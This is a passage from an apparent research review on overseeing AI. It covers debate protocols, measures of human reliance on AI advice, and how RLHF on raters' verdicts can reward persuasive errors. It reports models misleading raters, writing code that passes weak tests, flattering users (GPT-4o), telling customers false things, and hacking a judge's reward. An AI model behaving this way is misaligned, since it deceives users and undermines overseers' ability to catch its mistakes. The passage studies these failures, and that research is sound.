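*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed some of these limits. In its protocol, the prover splits a claim into parts and states an answer for each. If the challenger shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in a few answers, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks one part at random, and the debate continues there.

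Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of those 66 answers must be false, so checking one at random will find a false answer about a quarter of the time. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false answer is enough to change the result, and a random check might find it only 2% of the time. The sensitivity rule therefore excludes such narrow majorities.

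A false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, that probability is at least one in 64, so repeating the debate about 190 times would catch a dishonest prover with 95% probability. By comparison, three rounds of splitting into 99 parts would produce 970,299 leaves to check. The 190 human judgments are still far more than the single one in *Debate is efficient with your time*, because the challenger here does not need to know where the flaw is.

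The guarantee now covers each question separately, and honest play is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol that can only ask people questions cannot get by with much below ρ^d human judgments. A protocol that needs far fewer would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their answers. Findings about predictable errors might supply a little of that knowledge, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgment as if it were a program.

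Their proof also assumes that every human answer is correct. If people misjudge 1% of the leaf questions at random, an honest prover would fail at least one of 190 checks about 85% of the time. The judge could allow a few failures, but a dishonest prover might fail only one check in 64, or 1.6%, so telling the two apart would take many more checks. Asking different people would not correct a mistake they all share. Irving's rule allows for shared mistakes, but its guarantee requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving hoped to combine it with work on debaters with limited computing power, but was not very confident about the result.

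### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026) describe *When Debate Fails* as the first full attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate. The models debated reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Both debaters were copies of a small open model with one billion parameters, and larger AI models rather than people judged the final subclaims.

The training did not work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities in a sample debate stayed near 50%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it often wrote subclaims that were barely related to the claim they were meant to support. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

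Guan and Hou argue that the usual training methods may fail to find the honest strategies that the theory rewards. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the models could barely play the game, the debates were short, and no argument contained a deliberately hidden flaw. They recommend starting with leaf questions that software can mark reliably, so that the judge's mistakes do not interfere with training.

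## What is appropriate reliance when the overseer cannot check the answer?

Researchers measure appropriate reliance by how often people follow the AI when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Someone therefore has to know when the AI is right, which is a problem for most of the experiments described so far. Guan and Hou's advice to begin with questions that software can mark avoids this problem.

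### Trust that matches capability

The idea of appropriate reliance is older than language models. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people and automatic machines, Lee and See separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does. Too much trust leads people to misuse a machine. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

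Lee and See want trust to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the machine can do. They also want it to have high resolution, so that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and high specificity, so that trust depends on the particular function and moment. A rater whose trust is highly specific would not trust a model's legal advice just because the model is good at arithmetic.

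All of this assumes that people can find out what the machine can do. Lee and See describe three kinds of information they might use: the machine's record, how it works, and what its designers meant it for. An overseer who cannot check a model's answers to some questions has no reliable record of its performance on them, and few people can follow how a language model reaches an answer. Lee and See also observe that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. This fairly describes the overseer's position, which is a problem for a developer who hired the overseer to supervise.

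### Two ratios for two kinds of mistake

Lee and See gave examples of inappropriate reliance but no way to score it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice:

RAIR = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice / all wrong first answers that met correct advice

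Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people who were right keep their answer against wrong advice:

RSR = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both ratios leave out questions where the AI's advice matches the person's first answer, because nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

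Suppose someone answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right on 750 of them. The person's first answers are right 60% of the time, whether or not the AI is right:

| First answer | AI's advice | Questions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 450 | 450 |
| Wrong | Right | 300 | 240 |
| Right | Wrong | 150 | 90 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 100 | 0 |

RAIR is 240/300, or 80%, and RSR is 90/150, or 60%. The person ends up right on 780 questions, more than the AI's 750 or their own 600.

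Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios to test whether explanations help. They asked 199 people to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI that was right about 86% of the time. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. About half the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 30% | 39% |
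| RSR | 72% | 69% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The highlighting raised RAIR but did not significantly change RSR. Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR of 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people in the same group kept about 70% of their wrong answers when the advice was correct, so they were mostly sticking with their first answer. A high RSR is evidence of good judgment only if RAIR is also high.

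### When overriding helps

Whether an overseer's overrides improve the final answers also depends on how good the AI is. Let A be the AI's accuracy, and suppose that the overseer overrides a share H of its wrong answers and a share F of its right ones (the hit rate and false-alarm rate of signal detection theory). On a question with two possible answers, overriding a wrong answer makes it right and overriding a right one makes it wrong. Accuracy therefore changes by

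(1 − A)H − A × F

which is positive only when

H / F > A / (1 − A)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right. A rater weighing the evidence about a single answer must also consider these odds, but here the rule applies to everything the overseer overrides.

The person in the invented example overrode 90 of the AI's 250 wrong answers (36%) and 60 of its 750 right ones (8%), a ratio of 4.5. Someone with that ratio stops helping once the AI is right more than about 82% of the time:

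| AI's accuracy | H/F must exceed | Effect of H = 36% and F = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | +3.0 points |
| 90% | 9 | −3.6 points |
| 95% | 19 | −5.8 points |
| 99% | 99 | −7.6 points |

To help an AI that is right 99% of the time while still catching 36% of its errors, this person could override no more than about one right answer in 275. Real participants in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues fell short of a much less demanding requirement. They needed to reject the model's wrong answers at three times the rate of its right ones, but they rejected 38% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones, a ratio of about 2.

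*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the difference between correct and wrong overrides. It shows that when people override a share of answers more than twice the AI's error rate, they are always less accurate than if they had accepted every answer, however well they choose which ones to override. For an AI that is right 99% of the time, the limit is 2% of answers, and the person in the example would override about 8%.

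The rule treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm, any ratio above 1 is good enough at 99% accuracy. But the rule is too lenient for questions with many possible answers, because someone who correctly rejects an answer may replace it with another wrong one.

### What the ratios need

Calculating either ratio requires knowing the right answers. Schemmer and colleagues knew which hotel reviews were fake. Developers can use test questions that experts have checked, but only questions within the experts' own ability.

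Measuring RSR also requires questions that the person got right and the AI got wrong, and these become rarer as the AI improves. The example had 150 of them in 1,000. If the AI were right 99% of the time and the person got no better, only 6 in 1,000 would remain, and collecting 100 would take almost 17,000 questions. Someone who keeps 4 right answers out of 6 has an RSR of 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 96%. Such questions are already scarce, since people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions Xu and colleagues tested.

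Choosing questions the AI got wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues did, provides more cases of wrong advice but changes the task. When advice is wrong half the time, even a weak hint of a mistake justifies overriding it. If the AI had been right its usual 86% of the time and the people who saw highlighted words had behaved the same way, they would have scored about 67%, while copying the AI would have scored 86%. This estimate assumes their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the AI was right. A developer also can't select the AI's mistakes unless they already know which answers are wrong.

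Finally, an overseer's first answer may be only a guess. A person who cannot read code can guess whether a program is safe, and half of those guesses might be right by luck. Keeping a lucky guess raises RSR even though the person has shown no judgment. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions do not begin with a separate human answer, and that asking for one may anchor people to it.

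Researchers can avoid needing a first answer by measuring simpler rates. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, recommends measuring how often people accept correct output (1 − F in the override rule) and how often they catch incorrect output (H). Both rates still require known right answers, and the second requires enough incorrect output to estimate it.

### When accepting everything scores best

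Suppose the person in the example keeps an RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 60% while the AI's accuracy rises to 99%. The person would then be right on about 914 questions out of 1,000, while someone who accepts every AI answer without reading it would be right on 990.

Under some definitions of appropriate reliance, a person should defer to a more reliable AI even when they cannot check its answer. Schemmer and colleagues describe earlier work by Wang and colleagues, which concludes that a person who is right half the time should always rely on a machine that is right 99% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues agree for cases where the machine's errors are random, with no pattern that could help the person spot them. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which means deferring to the AI whenever it can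 be expected to do better than the person. Under the strategy-graded standard, deferring to such an AI is appropriate even when its answer turns out to be wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues' own yes-or-no definition goes to the other extreme, counting reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. A person who accepts every answer only matches the AI's accuracy and so never qualifies, but if the AI is right 99% of the time, hardly anyone else would qualify either.

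In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the question, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. This lets them separate reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. When they reanalysed data on law school admission questions from the study by Bansal and colleagues, they found that people followed the AI slightly too often, but that nearly all the loss was discrimination loss. An interface that only made people more sceptical would therefore have helped little.

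Guo and colleagues' method also shows how little an overseer can add to a much better AI. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, the AI was so consistently better than people that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from seeing the human answers. In the invented example, someone who always picked the right answer when either party had it would beat the AI by 15 points if the AI were 75% accurate, but by only 0.6 points if it were 99% accurate. Guo and colleagues assume that people can make their own prediction, which an overseer often can't.

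The person who lowers accuracy by 7.6 points would still help a developer find the AI's mistakes, unlike an overseer who accepts everything. Out of 1,000 answers, they would object to about 83. About 4% of the answers they objected to would be wrong, compared with 0.7% of those they accepted. If the developer has a better but more expensive check, and an objection leads to that check instead of replacing the answer, the developer can find over a third of the mistakes by rechecking about 8% of the answers.

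### Redefining what to measure

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance. Ten scored only the final decision, counting any accepted wrong answer as over-reliance. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two measured whether the AI's influence made decisions better or worse. If a person and an AI both start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, scoring only the final decision counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' approach excludes the case.

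Raees and Papangelis recommend standard measures, which would make experiments easier to compare. But all three approaches would still need a known right answer, and their review acknowledges that there often isn't one when AI generates text or images. The review also argues that people who follow a highly accurate AI on everything are not relying on it appropriately, because they are "merely complying with the system". This objection is sound for oversight, but a measure based on accuracy cannot detect that kind of compliance.

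Reporting separate figures for right and wrong advice would at least show when an improvement comes from deference. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised reliance on right advice (RAIR) compared with explanations that highlighted features, but lowered self-reliance when the advice was wrong (RSR) compared with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant.

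Complementarity means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that researchers should stop treating it as the goal. They begin with reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Here the process is a person and an AI working together under fixed rules. A patient or regulator is justified in accepting its output if the process usually gets such cases right, and a history of complementarity is one piece of evidence that it does.

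On this account, complementarity, in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable process. Nobody can improve on a perfect AI, yet a person who defers to it may still be part of a reliable process. A poor AI and an unskilled person can do better together than apart and still be wrong most of the time. Ferrario and colleagues therefore look for other evidence as well, such as whether the task measures the right thing, whether the tests cover the conditions of use, and whether an institution trains its users, audits errors and tracks updates to the AI.

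This explains how deference can be reasonable. But if the person always accepts the AI's answer, the reliability comes entirely from the AI, and the evidence for it has to come from something other than the person's verdicts. Ferrario and colleagues note that complementarity can be measured only afterwards, against known answers. Audits and validation tests usually need known answers too. Their account lists useful evidence for developers to collect, but it doesn't explain how to collect it for questions whose answers nobody can check.

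*Over-Relying on Reliance*, a position paper by Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), raises a different objection, from medicine. It argues that experiments which force people to accept or reject advice miss much of how doctors use it. A doctor may follow part of a treatment recommendation, or a wrong diagnosis may prompt a further test that helps the patient. Lee and See had already conceded that reliance is often a matter of degree. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of reliance where they fit, but they want researchers to study how AI affects a doctor's work as a whole.

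Overseers could benefit from a wider choice of verdicts, such as accepting part of an answer or asking for a test. Later events can also reveal a right answer that nobody knew at the time. For example, a doctor who could not check a diagnosis may see whether the patient recovers. But patients recover or fail to recover for many reasons, and a hidden flaw in a program may have no effect for years. A rater comparing two answers for training also has to choose between them before any later evidence is available.

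### Judging aims instead of answers

People could also set the AI's goal, by choosing its values or writing a specification of the task, and let software or another AI judge whether an answer meets that goal. Constitutional AI divides the work this way, and so did the checking of the Riemann proof.

This is attractive because people keep authority over their own aims even when a model overtakes them in mathematics or medicine. A patient may know better than any model how much pain they would accept for a longer life. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which studies how people choose among AI advisers with different recommendations and values, points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. RAIR and RSR count answers as right or wrong, so they do not apply to such choices.

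AI advice can also influence people's value judgments. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research in which AI advice affected moral judgments even when the advice was inconsistent. It also cites research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. An overseer who shares a model's stated values might therefore check its work less carefully.

It is also hard to know what values a model has. In discussing trust between people, Lee and See consider whether the other party has a motive to lie. They report that trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on that person's record. But an overseer cannot observe a model's aims directly, and an overseer who has to infer them from the model's work must judge work they may not understand.

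Choosing the right aim also takes factual knowledge. A hospital's managers might approve the goal of shorter waiting times without realising that a plan achieves it by turning away the patients who take longest to treat. They could correct the specification, but only after someone noticed the problem in the plan. No proof checker can verify whether a hospital plan meets its specification, so the managers would probably rely on an AI judge, and they would need some way to check its verdict too.

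## What changes when a model is trained on its checkers' verdicts?

In Skitka's flight experiments, the computer aid failed on events that the experimenters had picked in advance, regardless of where the students were looking. In most research on automation, the machine's errors may be hard to notice, but they likewise do not depend on what its user misses. Researchers can therefore measure how many errors people catch with a given display and expect that figure to stay roughly the same.

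Training on verdicts breaks this assumption. If raters catch one kind of mistake and approve another, training makes the first kind rarer and the second more common. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone or knowing anything about the raters beyond their scores. Ordinary machines slowly change in a similar way, because manufacturers fix the faults that users report and leave the ones nobody notices. RLHF goes further by making the unnoticed mistakes more common.

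### A selection example

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are correct, 38% are plainly wrong and 2% are persuasively wrong. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the persuasively wrong ones. Each round of training changes the mix according to

new share = old share × approval rate / average approval rate

After n rounds, the ratio of persuasive errors to correct answers is

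(2 / 60) × (0.95 / 0.90)ⁿ

which reaches 1 after about 63 rounds.

| Rounds | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasively wrong | Answers approved | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 60% | 86% |
| 1 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 85% | 62% |
| 3 | 96% | 0.1% | 4% | 90% | 7% |
| 30 | 86% | 0% | 14% | 91% | 5% |
| 63 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 93% | 5% |
| 100 | 12% | 0% | 88% | 94% | 5% |

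Approval rises in every round, so a developer who watched only approval would see steady improvement. The first few rounds do improve accuracy, because they remove the obvious errors. But by the third round, when accuracy is at its highest, raters catch only 7% of the remaining errors, down from 86% at the start, even though they are just as skilled.

In the example, raters never learn and the model never produces a new kind of answer. But real training can teach a model to solve more problems or to write more persuasive errors than it did at the start. The example also leaves out that developers combine several rewards, collect fresh verdicts, and stop training when results on other tests get worse.

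RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result about where training with such a penalty ends up if it works perfectly. In the notation used earlier for InstructGPT, the final model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

If the reward r is the logarithm of the approval rate, this is the same as running the example for 1/β rounds. The weaker the penalty, the further down the table training continues.

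The result also depends on the gap between 95% and 90%. If raters approved only 85% of the persuasive errors, they would never exceed 3% of answers. Most of the few errors left after training would still be persuasive, but they would not displace correct answers.

### How often the wrong answer scores higher

Shapira and colleagues looked for such gaps in cases of sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

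The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest, which were the majority. The same training pressure can therefore improve some answers and worsen others, depending on what the reward favors.

Under strong training, a few wrong answers with very high scores can come to dominate even when corrections score higher on average. But training has little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with a false suggestion. This is somewhat reassuring as models become more knowledgeable, although it applies only to mistakes the model rarely makes before training.

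These scores came from reward models, which only approximate raters' judgments. The experiment shows what training would reward, but not how often the raters themselves would have preferred the wrong answer.

### A disputed experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve assigned problems.

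For the stories, they tried two reward models. One was trained on chatbot users' general preferences, and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such stories. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This imitated human checkers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each story question, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely improved:

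| | Stories, general reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The raters tried at least as hard on the programs written after RLHF, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the logic of those programs was more tangled, so raters had to rely on tests instead of following it. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, and its mistake was easier to find.

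When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests the imperfect reward was responsible. They also tried a detector that works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it sees a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and concluded that the setup was unrealistic. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but during training the code cut them off after about 480. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough of the story to answer the question, so the model usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward model could not recognise the right answer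 either, because it was given only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the setting that used the general reward model. They gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had slipped from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the original model failed to improve, but the older model or the way they prompted it may have contributed to the decline.

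The critics did not retrain a model on the other two settings. On the programming task, they found a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

The original researchers replied that their design was realistic, since many developers lack the computing power to train on long texts and have to shorten them. They had withheld the story from the reward model to represent a rater with too little time to check a long document, and they pointed to earlier debate experiments in which judges could not read the story either. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

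The comparison with debate is weak because judges in those experiments had verified quotations and, in the debates, an opponent's objections. The cuts also reversed the usual problem of scalable oversight, since raters had the whole story and the model had seen only a tenth of it. The model could raise its score only by arguing more convincingly, so the story results are poor evidence about a model that knows the right answer and could give it. The programming results are less compromised, but they come from ten students and one small model.

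Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study for the rerun. They argue that a model would have to exploit the reward model before it could exploit people, and they saw no sign of reward-model exploitation after the repairs. But accuracy can improve while the remaining errors become harder to catch, as in the first three rounds of the selection example. Nobody has tested whether raters would accept more of the repaired model's wrong answers than they did before training.

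Both sides agree on the general risk. Chandna and colleagues say that, in theory, training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in deployed products. Those cases involved feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from feedback from hired raters.

### When users supply the verdicts

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

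OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The update did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured users' approval, which the new reward had also encouraged. The trial users could not reveal a weakness they shared with the users whose feedback had trained the model, just as InstructGPT's separate raters could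 not.

OpenAI did not publish how much each change contributed, so we can't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. Shapira and colleagues offer an untested reason to suspect the ratings. They conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer, because a user with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. An independent rater may not have the same belief.

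Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a similar incentive under controlled conditions. An AI shopping assistant had information about three products, while the customer could see only their prices and asked about a particular feature. The researchers compared a small model before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. They then counted how often it said that the cheapest product had the feature:

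| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The information was missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the model had access to the truth, unlike the model with the shortened stories, but it still made the false claim two-thirds of the time. To estimate the model's beliefs, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to each option. These beliefs changed less than the model's claims to the customer did, so training seems mainly to have weakened the connection between the two.

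That result is the more worrying one for overseers of a knowledgeable model, because it means better information does not guarantee more accurate reports. However, the reward depended on satisfaction at the time of the conversation. Customers who rated the assistant after using the product would have penalised many of the false claims.

### How far AI can move people

The danger of training on verdicts also depends on how easily a model can change a verdict. In the persuasion experiments mentioned earlier, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

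Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else. The AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the same AI did not close the gap. But when the AI had to write messages as short as a person's, and at a person's speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of its usual 37.

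The AI also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average.

These experiments measured attitudes and donations, not accuracy. A policy proposal has no correct rating, so a shift in opinion may be an improvement or a mistake. The researchers also told the AI to persuade and did not train it on the participants' reactions. The results show that a model can shift an overseer's opinion, but not that ordinary training would lead it to do so.

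The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Most of the change in attitudes had faded when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, but this would not protect training, because a rater gives a verdict immediately.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, did use questions with right answers. People took a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others:

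| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| People paid to persuade | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude affected their accuracy more than human persuaders did, raising it when Claude argued for the right answer and lowering it when Claude argued for a wrong one. If Claude argued for right and wrong answers equally often, people would average about 69%, slightly worse than working alone.

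Participants became harder to mislead. Their agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their agreement with its right answers did not fall significantly. Those who had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers were less likely to follow Claude afterwards. This defence works only if the person can tell that the AI is wrong on some questions, and a more capable model would give its overseer fewer such questions.

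In an earlier study, some of the same researchers selected an AI's replies for persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

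With open models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although the reward did not favour false claims. The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

### Which cues stop being informative

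People who cannot check an answer directly look for signs of quality, such as a confident tone. Suppose 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones sound confident. A confident tone then doubles the odds that an answer is right. If training rewards confidence until 98% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones sound confident, the tone raises those odds by only about 3%. People rating the answers may still trust it because it used to be a useful sign.

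Training on checkers' verdicts is likely to make a model's stated confidence less reliable, because a model can sound sure of a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, according to research cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of models' expressed overconfidence to a small set of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of these components made stated confidence considerably more accurate. The study tested only models that had already been through post-training, so it could not show whether that training had created the problem, but earlier work found that RLHF can make it worse.

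It is also easy to make a wrong answer longer, more technical or more tidily formatted. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. They then compared reward models' choices with the majority choice of three people.

The reward models and people disagreed on about 39% of pairs overall, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. Across the five features, the correlation between the features and the reward models' choices was 0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. So the reward models favoured features that people in the test slightly disliked. Disagreement fell to 32.5% after extra training on examples where the embellished answer lost.

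In such cases the reward model has exaggerated a pattern in the raters' data, and a person who reads the final output may still notice the padding. Failures are more serious when the output persuades the reader too. The number of claims in an answer may be one cue that persuades readers. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, it predicted changes in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Evidence on confident wording is less consistent. Liu, Salvi and colleagues found that words such as "completely" helped explain Claude's advantage over people, but in the 2026 experiments the AI used fewer such words than its human rivals and was still more persuasive.

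Fluency and consistency can become less useful to checkers in the same way. In the study by Si and colleagues, self-contradiction was the clue that most often exposed wrong explanations. It became less common after RLHF in Wen and colleagues' story experiment. The training that Zhu and colleagues studied may also have made wrong answers harder to spot.

A source or a test gives better protection if a wrong answer can't pass it as easily as a right one. But even a real test becomes less useful if the reward depends on too narrow a version of it. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, passing a few simple tests was useful evidence of whether a program was correct until training rewarded the model for passing two of them.

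## Can an opposing critic keep a judge reliable during training?

A critic may stay effective longer than a fixed test, because developers can train it alongside the model to look for flaws in whatever the model has learned to write. The debates judged by people could not test this, because the AI debaters were already trained and did not learn from the verdicts.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that training models to win debates made their judge more accurate. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the study could not show whether training would improve the models' own answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested this in 2026.

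### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

The Google DeepMind team trained one model in two roles. As the solver, it wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. As the critic, it read a solution and wrote an objection. A smaller model, the judge, then read the problem, the solution and the objection, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward, r, was the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. If six votes favoured the solver, for example, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The critic therefore gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one.

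The judge was frozen, meaning its settings never changed. It could solve 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the training. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded the solver for matching them.

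They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong solutions it accepts, TN the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN the number of correct solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

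Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.69. Later in training, the solver still gets 70 right, but the judge now accepts 68 of them and 24 of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions rises from 69% to 92%, while the MCC falls to 0.29. The team treated a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

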